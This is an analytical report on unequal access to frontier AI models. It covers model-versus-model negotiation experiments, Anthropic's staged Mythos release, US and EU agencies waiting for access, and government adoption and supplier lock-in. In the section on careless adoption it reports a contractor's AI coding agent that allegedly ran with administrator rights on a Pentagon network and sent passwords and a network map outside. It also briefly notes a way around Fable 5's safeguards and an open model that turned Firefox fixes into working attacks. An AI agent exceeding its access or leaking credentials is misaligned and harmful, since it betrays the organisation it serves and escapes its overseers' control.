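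Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got the larger share of the joint profit whether it was selling or buying. GPT-5.2 kept about 65 per cent, or $931 on average, when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini. When the two swapped roles, GPT-5-mini kept 48 per cent, or $680. GPT-5.2 did better partly because it held out longer. Unequal pairs created about as much joint profit as equal ones, so the stronger model mostly gained what the weaker one lost.

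When models from different companies negotiated, the more capable one didn't reliably win. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, found nearly all the available profit when it played against itself, but as a seller it kept only 27 per cent against the flagships of OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 per cent in the same role. A ministry could therefore buy a very capable model and still get poor terms because the model concedes too easily. Project Deal couldn't have shown this because both its models came from one company.

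Patience mattered more than either the model or the company. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side minded delay, by giving each a number δ. A profit of π agreed in round t was then worth

δ^(t − 1) × π

to that side. With δ at 0.9, an agreement in the third round keeps 81 per cent of its value, while with δ at 0.4 it keeps only 16 per cent. In the games between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67 per cent of the profit when they were the patient side and about 26 per cent when the seller was. That is a swing of some 40 percentage points, compared with 17 for swapping the models.

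A regulator with a statutory deadline is often the impatient side, and a better model won't change the deadline. The regulator could easily tell its agent to bargain as though it had plenty of time, but an opponent who knows the deadline might not be convinced.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), negotiating agents that were told the other side's preferences described them accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. They made concessions the other side valued without demanding enough in return. The opening offers largely determined the result. Good epistemic tools may therefore give little advantage in a negotiation until agents learn to use what they know.

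The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini also allow a rough guess at k, which expressed how much strength counts in the earlier model of a contest. Economists sometimes use the same formula for how two sides divide a prize. Averaged over both roles, GPT-5.2 got 59 per cent of the profit and GPT-5-mini 41, so if s is the ratio of their strengths,

s^k ≈ 1.4

If GPT-5.2 was twice as strong, k is about 0.5, and a side with 64 times its opponent's strength would get about 89 per cent of the profit. If GPT-5.2 was eight times as strong, k is about 0.17, and a side with the same 64-fold lead would get 67 per cent. Nobody has a scale for determining which ratio is right. On either assumption, though, strength matters less here than in the setting where the regulator won one case in nine.

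### When the weaker side gains too

A good bargaining agent can also find deals that people would have missed. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, so a swap could benefit both sides. Everyone played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on their own ideas, and one with a delegate that could play for them. Players could decline the help on any turn.

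When some players used the delegate, counterparts acting without AI gained 21.6 per cent more, because the delegate proposed better swaps. Groups made significantly larger total gains only in the games with the delegate, yet 44 per cent of participants liked the adviser best and only 19 per cent the delegate. This supports the finding from Project Deal that people are poor judges of which AI serves them best. The experiment is weaker evidence about unequal access, because all three players in a game could use the same AI.

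People without an AI assistant could still lose money if companies raise prices for everyone to recover what they lose to assistants. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated 30 car-rental markets in which half the customers had assistants that could cancel an unwanted extra charge. Before sellers reacted, customers with assistants saved $13.70 per rental day. Sellers then raised their daily rates, which reduced the saving to $8.70. A simpler model had predicted that this would cost customers without assistants $3.60 a day, but their spending rose by only about $0.40, with a confidence interval from −$0.60 to $1.30. Sellers had cut hidden fees for everyone as they raised the daily rate.

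Language models played both the customers and the sellers, and the simulated customers read the rental terms on more than 80 per cent of days. Hardly any real customers do that, so although the simulation shows how people without AI could escape harm, it is poor evidence that they will.

### From used bicycles to lawsuits and treaties

When both agents used models from the same company, the stronger one got better terms in most of the experiments. These results are much weaker evidence about high-stakes disputes. Project Deal's volunteers worked for an AI company that sells the stronger model at a higher price, and they were trading with colleagues. One of them wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." The stakes were small, and newer models have since replaced the ones in all these studies. Most importantly, a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike may still be better off than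 before, while the loser of a lawsuit usually isn't.

In litigation, a judge decides the outcome, so the question is whether better AI changes the ruling. Researchers could test this by having lawyers prepare both sides of the same cases, randomly giving one side the stronger model, and having retired judges rule without knowing which side had it. Experts with plenty of time would also need to decide each case, so that researchers could tell whether the stronger model helped the court find the truth or helped the wrong side win.

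Lobbying is harder to score, because the people harmed by a bad rule may not be involved in the discussions. One experiment could give officials briefs on an invented regulation, vary the strength of the lobbyist's AI and the official's AI separately, and measure how much of the evidence omitted from the briefs the officials found. If upgrading both AIs left the officials no better informed, that would be good evidence of an arms race.

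In diplomacy, the same countries negotiate with each other for decades, and parliaments can reject what their negotiators sign. An agent that extracts every possible concession might produce a treaty that soon collapses. A useful trial would need experienced negotiators, several rounds, and a chance for a side that feels cheated to withdraw. Project Deal's agents faced no risk of such a withdrawal.

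Public services might be the easiest place to start experimenting. Sharp and colleagues worry that affluent people will use better agents to get more out of health and legal systems. Benefits agencies decide thousands of similar claims, so researchers could randomly give claimants stronger or weaker agents and compare how many in each group win their appeals.

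## Who gets the strongest models first, and who faces them without: case reports

Project Deal assigned the stronger model at random, but elsewhere the developer usually decides who gets stronger models, and in 2026 the US government sometimes intervened. A new model tends to reach the developer's staff first, then partners the developer chooses, then paying customers. Free users often get a smaller model. People who rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, wait until someone releases one as good.

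### How long each group waits

In August 2026, Anthropic described a model that it used internally but had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its staff used the model, called Model 2, heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though it was much smaller than the jump a few months earlier from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skill.

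By November, the gap between what AI companies had and what outsiders could use seemed to have grown. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises a 24 November Axios report citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports another option, which was to offer the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

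These accounts come from anonymous staff, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But an internal-only policy would make a delay of weeks or months indefinite. A regulator could then face a company whose best analysis came from a system that no outsider could rent, which is close to the situation Finnveden wanted to avoid.

Recent findings in cryptography show what a company can learn from an unreleased model. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that American security agencies issued a public warning on 2 December and saw no immediate, widespread threat. But the National Security Agency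 urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the same move for their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027. A foreign bank could not have known to hurry until someone told it. The secrecy was justified because early publication could have helped attackers, but for a time only two companies and one government had the information and could plan around it.

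When a developer releases a model in stages, selected partners may get it only weeks before the public. In late June, OpenAI's chief executive told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati. Gradient's *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026) dates the model's general release to 9 July, about two weeks later. Anthropic took nine weeks to get from announcing Mythos Preview to selling a public version.

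Individuals can use GPT-6.2 Astra cheaply. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that it is available for $20 a month. Heavy use costs more. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Astra at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and $40 per million it writes. If a company had 100 agents each read a merger file of ten million tokens, reading alone would cost $8,000. That is trivial for a company planning a takeover, but a small agency might need someone's approval to spend that much.

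The delay for free users is harder to measure. Google offered a free tier for Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November, two days after it released the more expensive Gemini 4 Carbon. Free users got a Gemini 4 model almost as soon as paying customers did, but it was the cheaper one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a common index of test results. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison uses only public models, so it leaves out any lead that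 developers have with private ones.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with an average of four months for general capability earlier in the year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months.

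Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the configuration that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A city council could rent a larger open model from a hosting company, but if it may not send confidential files to outsiders, it is limited to models that its own machines can run.

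| Step | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff to anyone else | Anthropic's Model 2 | No release planned |
| Selected partners to general release | GPT-5.6 | About 2 weeks |
| Selected partners to general release | Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | 9 weeks after the announcement |
| Best public closed model to best open-weight model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days on 3 December |
| The same, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days on 3 December |
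| The same, cybersecurity only | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Frontier to models for consumer hardware | Epoch AI's 2025 estimate | Up to a year |

Nobody should add these delays together, because they come from different models and tests.

### The staged release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

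Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside organisations that received the model to secure their own software, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received it, and many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the restriction. It had no safeguards good enough to stop the public from using the model for attacks, and it wanted defenders to repair important software before other developers caught up. An Anthropic official expected other developers to take six to 18 months to catch up, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

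Two weeks after the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access to Mythos, although the NSA was using it and a Commerce Department centre was reportedly testing it. CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services. The NSA had the model even though it belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

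It isn't clear why CISA didn't have full access to Mythos Preview at launch. Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model, and neither would comment. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, but Axios couldn't establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its request. CISA got full access in June, about two months after the launch, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the White House office in charge of cyber policy had not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model.

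The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer for Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU body to get access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that the agency began testing a successor, Mythos 5, only in September, five months after the original Mythos announcement. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

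That contrast might mean OpenAI was more willing to share, or that the EU was in a stronger position. In August, between Anthropic's announcement and OpenAI's release, the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable. Thirty members of the European Parliament had also called for ENISA to get access. The European Commission hasn't said whether the pressure made any difference.

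A researcher quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* suggested that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, since the UK institute had a proven record and the EU's AI Office was an "unknown quantity". If developers do choose testers this way, public bodies that already have technical staff will get models early and learn from them, while bodies without such staff will find it harder to build a record. This is one way the compounding Vaintrob describes could work between governments.

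Other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, Axios reported in a June newsletter. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced access for about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

A week later everyone could buy a version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but automatically passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Insiders and the public now differed mostly in what they had permission to use. When Anthropic updated both models in November, it released them on the same day at the same price, but only verified organisations could use the one with fewer safeguards. A hospital's security team may therefore get a new model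 as soon as insiders do and still find that it blocks some of the team's legitimate work.

### Access that a government can withdraw

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both of its new models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by disabling them for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

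*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first, and that Fable 5 became available worldwide again at the end of June. During the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, so the model came out in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

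For a foreign regulator or hospital, this episode may matter more than the usual delay of a few weeks. A public body that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost the model overnight through no fault of its own. Open-weight models are weaker, but nobody else can switch off a copy already running on the user's own machines.

### How much of a head start was left

The value of early access depends on how soon attackers get something as good. Suppose they can download an equivalent model L months after the first defenders receive theirs. An organisation that waits A months for access and then needs F months to find and fix its flaws has

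L − A − F

months to spare. If L is six and a half months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity, and the repairs take three, a founding partner finishes three and a half months early. An organisation that waits two months, as CISA did, finishes a month and a half early. One that waits five months, as ENISA did, finishes a month and a half too late. (The example simplifies the agencies' role, since they mostly help other people protect their systems.)

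The lag L may not be six and a half months. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already closed much of the gap, and Axios reported that month that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones in two security evaluations. AISI and Epoch AI later measured lags of several months. If Uren is right, the slower agencies missed most of the useful period. If the lag was several months, the restriction gave defenders time to prepare, and the order in which they got access mattered.

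The Mythos case shows that a public body can be left waiting for a model directly relevant to its work while private companies use it. It can't show how common this is, because reporters have little reason to write about agencies that get access on time. It also doesn't show that CISA or ENISA made worse decisions in the meantime, and none of these reports describes an attack that earlier access would have prevented.

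### More reports than people can check

Early access also created a lot of work. By early June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. That averages about 200 each in around two months, though the largest companies probably found far more. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying them, telling the right people and writing fixes.

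The partners' own use of AI seems to have helped. Many used Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release. Maintainers of open-source software, some of them volunteers, are in a weaker position because anybody can send them a report. The *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, an index of writing about the model, lists an article by Brockmeier on how AI-driven reports are disrupting coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling maintainers about a flaw privately so they can fix it before attackers learn of it. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source organisations, offered 25 times as much in free model use, and began working on ways to make reports easier to sort. The free use can also go towards writing patches, but maintainers still have to find time to review them.

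Suppose a team can check 20 reports a week and used to receive 15. If AI raises that to 60 a week, the backlog grows by 40 a week and passes 2,000 within a year. A screening model that rejects half of the reports would slow the growth to 10 a week, and one that rejects two thirds would stop it. If six of the 60 reports describe real flaws and the model wrongly rejects a tenth of those, the team misses a real flaw about every 12 days.

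Screening also doesn't help with a large number of accurate reports, because each real flaw needs a fix that doesn't break something else, and customers then have to install the fix.

AI regulators have a similar problem with whole models. The EU's AI Office began enforcing its new powers with 36 people, according to The Next Web. In ten days that November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released seven models. To examine them all, the office could have assigned about five people to each, with nobody left for its other duties. ENISA adds some testing capacity, but The Next Web notes that it is not a large organisation either. The AI Office could use models to help with the testing, but it would need to know whether those models share the faults it is looking for.

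Courts and public consultations could be harder to protect than software projects, whose maintainers can stop accepting reports from strangers. A court can't ignore a lawsuit just because it suspects that a chatbot wrote it. An agency that receives 10,000 differently worded letters about a proposed rule could use AI to group them by argument, which might leave only a few dozen points to read. But the agency still wouldn't know whether 10,000 people hold those views or one lobbyist does.

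Some of the extra volume may come from people with strong cases who have finally found help writing their appeals, which would be a good sign. If a benefits office gets twice as many appeals, it would need to track what share succeed to tell whether the new ones are strong or hopeless. If the success rate holds steady, the office was probably turning away many people who had a good case.

### Smaller groups that kept up

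Mozilla is a good example of a smaller organisation using AI to defend itself. It has to protect its browser, Firefox, against attackers who may include foreign governments. In an account listed in the Mythos directory, Grinstead and colleagues describe how they used Mythos Preview to make Firefox more secure. They counted more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. Many of those bugs were presumably already there for attackers to find.

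Firefox's repairs can also help attackers. Its code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the update reaches users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. Mozilla can now find flaws much faster, but it also has to deliver the repairs faster. And it had the restricted model within weeks of the launch, so its success is stronger evidence that early access helps than that latecomers can catch up.

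Other small groups have benefited from AI without early access to the strongest models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, so it had a reason to choose encouraging examples. The broadcaster and the farmers can also manage with older models because they are working on shared problems rather than competing with anyone.

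## Attempts to change who adopts AI, and the risks they carry

Mozilla got Mythos Preview early because Anthropic chose to include it, while CISA and ENISA had to wait. Governments and charities can also try to change who adopts AI. They can make it easier for public bodies to buy and use AI, pay for tools that companies neglect, influence which groups get strong models first, or restrict how the most powerful adopters use them.

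### Helping public bodies adopt

Vaintrob looks first for measures that would make the US government's adoption of AI both faster and safer. She thinks it is a mistake to ask simply whether adoption should speed up or slow down, because nobody controls a single rate for the whole government, and a general push in either direction would speed up some dangerous uses or block some safe ones. If one agency has checked a system's security, others could accept its approval and skip months of repeated work. Clear rules about which uses are low-risk would reassure cautious officials and leave more time for checking the dangerous ones. An agency that paid its technical staff better could test a product before buying it and notice when the price was too high.

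The General Services Administration (GSA) has tried several of these measures. Its OneGov programme, which included the one-dollar deals for ChatGPT and Claude, negotiates prices for the whole government. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI, making it available to about 3.4 million people. The GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform for using AI models. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, a GSA official argues that the platform saves each agency months of security paperwork and long trials that newer models may make obsolete. Around the start of October 2026, the GSA issued a standard contract clause for AI. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that some earlier commenters on the clause were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

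These programmes have greatly improved access, but there is little evidence about their effect on decisions. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that the GSA credits its AI deals with saving $1.4 billion across about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 each. This seems to be mostly the discount on the normal price, which would be the same whether or not employees used the software. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* reports that 3.5 million federal employees used ChatGPT, but OpenAI counted only a little over a million government employees with access to it.

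The official lists of AI use cases don't settle the matter either. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, accounting for more than a quarter of the increase across all agencies. NASA told FedScoop that it had mainly changed what it reported and had made no major change in how it used AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

The very low prices have also begun to end. Since October 2026, agencies have paid for ChatGPT by usage, at a 50 per cent discount that lasts until the end of 2028. Claude has moved to a similar arrangement with a 40 per cent discount. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* describes agencies struggling with "dependency on promotional pricing".

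Paying by use suits a small agency that asks occasional questions, since there is no minimum purchase. But heavier use now costs more. If the half-price offer applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, a regulator would pay about $4,000 each time it had 100 agents read the merger file from the earlier example. An analyst quoted by FedScoop warns that a few heavy users can run up a disproportionate share of the bill. A manager with a fixed budget might then discourage the officials who have learned to use AI best.

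### Whether delay leads to a rush

Vaintrob also argues that slow adoption is dangerous because it may end in a rush. An agency that starts early can train its staff, try AI on low-stakes work and build some of its own tools. One that waits until a scandal or a new administration forces it to automate may have only months to do it, with little time for testing. By then the systems will probably be more capable, and so more dangerous if they go wrong. Fewer companies may be selling them, which would weaken the government's bargaining position.

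The argument depends on whether starting early really prevents the rush. Suppose gradual adoption causes mistakes that cost 1 unit, a rushed rollout causes mistakes that cost 5, and an agency that waits has a probability p of ending up in a rush. If starting now rules out a rush, it costs 1, while waiting costs 5p on average. Starting now is then safer if p is above 20 per cent. But if starting now only halves the chance of a rush, the average cost is

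1 + 2.5p

and p has to be above 40 per cent. If starting now makes no difference to the chance of a rush, it just adds to the cost. (The example leaves out the benefits of AI, which favour starting.) Vaintrob acknowledges that steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks, or give them an appetite for more automation than they can handle safely.

Her gradual path also requires people to supervise the new systems, and the US government has been losing staff. It hired about 68,000 people in 2025 while about 317,000 left, according to IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* (2026). Agencies signed several AI deals in the same year. An agency that has already lost a team may have to rely on AI before testing it properly, and may have nobody left who can do the work if the AI fails.

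An alleged incident at the Pentagon shows how careless adoption could happen whether official adoption is fast or slow. WIRED reported in October 2026 that a contractor had connected a personal AI coding agent to a Pentagon network, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. The agent reportedly ran for about two months with administrator rights and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture, the contractor's employer, says an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations. If the report is right, slower official adoption might not have helped, because people who lack an approved tool may be more tempted to bring their own.

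Vaintrob also wants contingency plans in case the government stays slow to adopt AI. To prepare for a later rush, outside groups could build and test tools in advance and recruit AI experts ready to join agencies at short notice, under an existing law that lets agencies borrow staff from other organisations. If the federal government became too weak to respond at all, she suggests relying more on independent auditors, on institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and on safety agreements made directly with AI companies. These would be poor substitutes for a working regulator, since an auditor without legal powers can examine only what a company agrees to show.

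### Officials' judgement and independence from suppliers

Critics of faster adoption worry that officials who rely on AI will become worse at judging without it. Forethought calls a more general version of this risk "epistemic dependency" and thinks it could make people more vulnerable to misleading tools. There is little evidence from government. Britain's trade department, for example, measured how well its staff worked with Copilot, but didn't test whether they later got worse at working without it.

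An agency could test this by randomly choosing some cases for staff to decide without AI. Suppose an office decides 1,000 appeals a month and AI cuts the time for each from two hours to one. Deciding 50 of them without AI would reduce the monthly time saved from 1,000 hours to 950. Staff would stay in practice, and the office could see whether their unaided decisions were getting worse. Vaintrob wants qualified people ready to take over if an automated system fails, which requires them to keep their skills.

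The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic provides better evidence about dependence on suppliers. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Secretary announced that it would be labelled a supply-chain risk.

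The Pentagon couldn't comply with the order immediately. Claude was deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and experts said nobody could remove it overnight, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*, which draws on BBC reporting. More than six months after the order, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still unfinished. A benefits agency with one AI supplier and a small IT department would probably find it much harder to switch than the Pentagon, which had a huge budget and agreements with eight other technology companies for its classified systems.

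A supplier can profit from the difficulty of changing suppliers even when there is no political dispute. If switching would cost an agency $3 million in testing, retraining and new software, its current supplier can charge up to $3 million more than an equally good rival before the agency would save money by leaving.

Using several suppliers from the start should help. At the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its general AI platform, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration has also asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. With its own computers, the government could run open-weight models, though it would still depend on companies for the strongest closed models.

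Independence also depends on how officials see the companies. Vaintrob suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it. A senior AI adviser at the Transportation Department told a forum in 2026 that government employees should stop seeing themselves as industry's competitors and be honest with their industry partners about their own problems and needs. That is sensible advice for officials buying AI, but the merger regulator shouldn't tell the company which of its claims the regulator's staff can't check.

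### Building tools that markets neglect

Cheaper access to general models does little for uses that nobody has built a working tool for. Forethought therefore proposes finding out what each neglected tool lacks and supplying it. Someone who wants AI to warn officials about bad decisions could collect records of past mistakes and use them to train a model. Someone who wants better negotiation tools could write a test that scores the deals they reach, since developers tend to improve what they can measure. If a tool works but few people use it, a simpler interface or a brand that people trust may help more than a better model. Forethought also wants funders and AI companies to set aside computing power for these tools, because as AI automates research, progress will depend increasingly on what people use that power for.

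Data may be the most urgent of these. Forethought points out that people have to create some of it, by recording researchers' discussions or collecting examples of wise decisions, and more AI labour may not speed this up much. It also suggests training models only on text from before a chosen date, so that researchers could test forecasting methods on past events without waiting years for results.

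Forethought's design sketches describe what such tools might look like. One would show a politician's or newspaper's track record on a given subject, and another would brief an official on the facts relevant to a coming decision. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* includes a system for helping groups of up to 300 people to agree. If 200 residents were arguing about a new bus route, the system would interview each resident privately, map where they agree and disagree, and look for people who may know something the others have missed. It would then draft a proposal, ask for objections and revise it until most residents could accept it.

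Some of these tools already exist. Forethought says that the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system, did a version of this facilitation and that participants found it valuable. It also mentions Chord, a facilitation service. The most widely used tool is probably Elicit, an AI research assistant that began at a research lab called Ought and later became a separate company. 80,000 Hours says it has helped millions of researchers. But researchers already spend their days looking for evidence, and it is much less clear that ministers or diplomats will use such tools. Forethought expects governments to adopt coordination tools later than businesses because they face less commercial pressure.

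Oversight bodies may be a good place to start. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside US agencies and already have legal access to many internal documents. Forethought proposes a tool that would examine records an agency had withheld from the public and judge whether its stated legal reasons were valid. The records would stay inside the inspector general's secure system, and the work would need no new legal powers. Developers could first test a similar system on public documents from old cases, such as the Enron emails, to see whether it finds the known contradictions.

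Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think about 30 per cent of the existential-risk field should already be working on helpful AI applications, and that more than half might do so later. 80,000 Hours would start with only a few hundred people because there are few job openings and it is unclear which projects will be useful. It also worries about side effects, such as a system that forecasts very well making AI better at planning in dangerous ways. A fact-checker seems safer. 80,000 Hours admits that it may be underrating this work. Starting with a few hundred people seems easier to justify until more public bodies use the existing tools.

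### Paying for results

Most support for neglected tools pays people to try, through grants or fellowships. A funder could instead promise to pay only if a tool works, as governments did when they promised to buy COVID-19 vaccines. Take the earlier outbreak-forecasting system, which costs $10 million to build and would earn its builder $5 million. If it has a probability q of working, a promised payment P makes it worth building when

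q × (5 + P) > 10

with P in millions of dollars. If the system has an even chance of working, the payment has to be more than $15 million. The funder would then pay about $7.5 million on average, for a project worth $40 million to society on average after building costs. A grant of $7.5 million would cost the same, but the funder would lose it if the project failed, and the builder would have less reason to finish.

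This works only if the funder can define success in advance. A health department could pay for forecasts that are more accurate than its current ones over two years. A contract for a tool that makes ministers wiser would be much harder to write, and a builder might meet its terms without helping anyone. Forethought's closest proposal is a prize for better benchmarks, which would make later contracts easier to write.

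Another objection is that charities may soon be unable to afford the computing power that the best tools require. Forethought suggests that smaller organisations could then focus on testing other people's tools and publishing the results. Testing tools costs less than building them, and the published results would reward companies for making trustworthy ones.

### Everyone at once, or defenders first

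Finnveden wants groups that check one another to get strong epistemic tools at about the same time, while the Mythos release gave defenders a head start. The better approach depends on what the tool does. A software flaw is most dangerous before someone fixes it, so releasing a hacking model to everyone at once could do serious harm. A system that forecasts unemployment has no similar period of danger, so there is little reason to make an opposition party wait for it.

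Some tools fall between these cases. Forethought describes "charter tech", which would analyse an organisation's rules to predict how people might exploit them. A parliament could use it to repair its procedures, but a would-be dictator could use the same analysis to plan a coup. Forethought thinks wide and open access makes this technology much safer, because more people can notice a weakness and object when someone exploits it. That seems right for rules that a parliament can change in a week, but wide access is less reassuring when the weakness is in a constitution that takes years to amend.

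The US government already has a form of staged access that favours part of the state. Forethought's proposals on government deployment say that, under a recent executive order, at least some federal bodies will get frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. By the earlier calculation, a 30-day lead means only about 12 per cent more capability if AI doubles every six months, or 26 per cent if it doubles every three. But a month is long enough to find many software flaws. An intelligence agency could report them for repair or keep them for spying, and a congressional committee without the same model might be unable to check which it had done. Giving cleared staff at oversight bodies access on the same day would reduce this problem without releasing the model to attackers.

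OpenAI has also supported wide access by extending its government discount to state, local and tribal governments. It says the deal expands access to about 23 million people. A city council can now get the same models as a federal department at the same discount, but it may still lack people who know how to use them.

### Coordination tools in the hands of small groups

Wide access to coordination tools is risky because they could help companies fix prices or a few officials plan a coup. Large groups might seem to gain more from these tools, since they find it harder to organise. Five companies form only 10 pairs that might need to reach an understanding, while 1,000 customers form 499,500, so if AI makes each conversation take almost no effort, the customers are spared far more work.

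But a cartel's main problems are staying secret and stopping its members from cheating. Suppose five cement companies agree to keep prices high. Each can make extra money by secretly undercutting the others, so the agreement tends to break down. Under the confidential monitoring that Forethought sketches, an AI auditor could read each company's records, report whether it had kept its promise, and then delete the data. This could help countries enforce an arms treaty, but it could also help the cement companies catch a cheat while leaving little evidence for regulators.

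Forethought takes this risk seriously and isn't sure which coordination tools are good overall, but it gives several reasons for working on them anyway. The benefits could be very large, including helping the rest of society to organise against small groups. Forethought also thinks somebody will almost certainly build the tools eventually, perhaps with less care. And some of them, such as open facilitation for large groups, seem hard to misuse. This last reason is the most convincing. If the tools are coming anyway, that is a good reason to work on safeguards, but not necessarily to build the confidential ones sooner.

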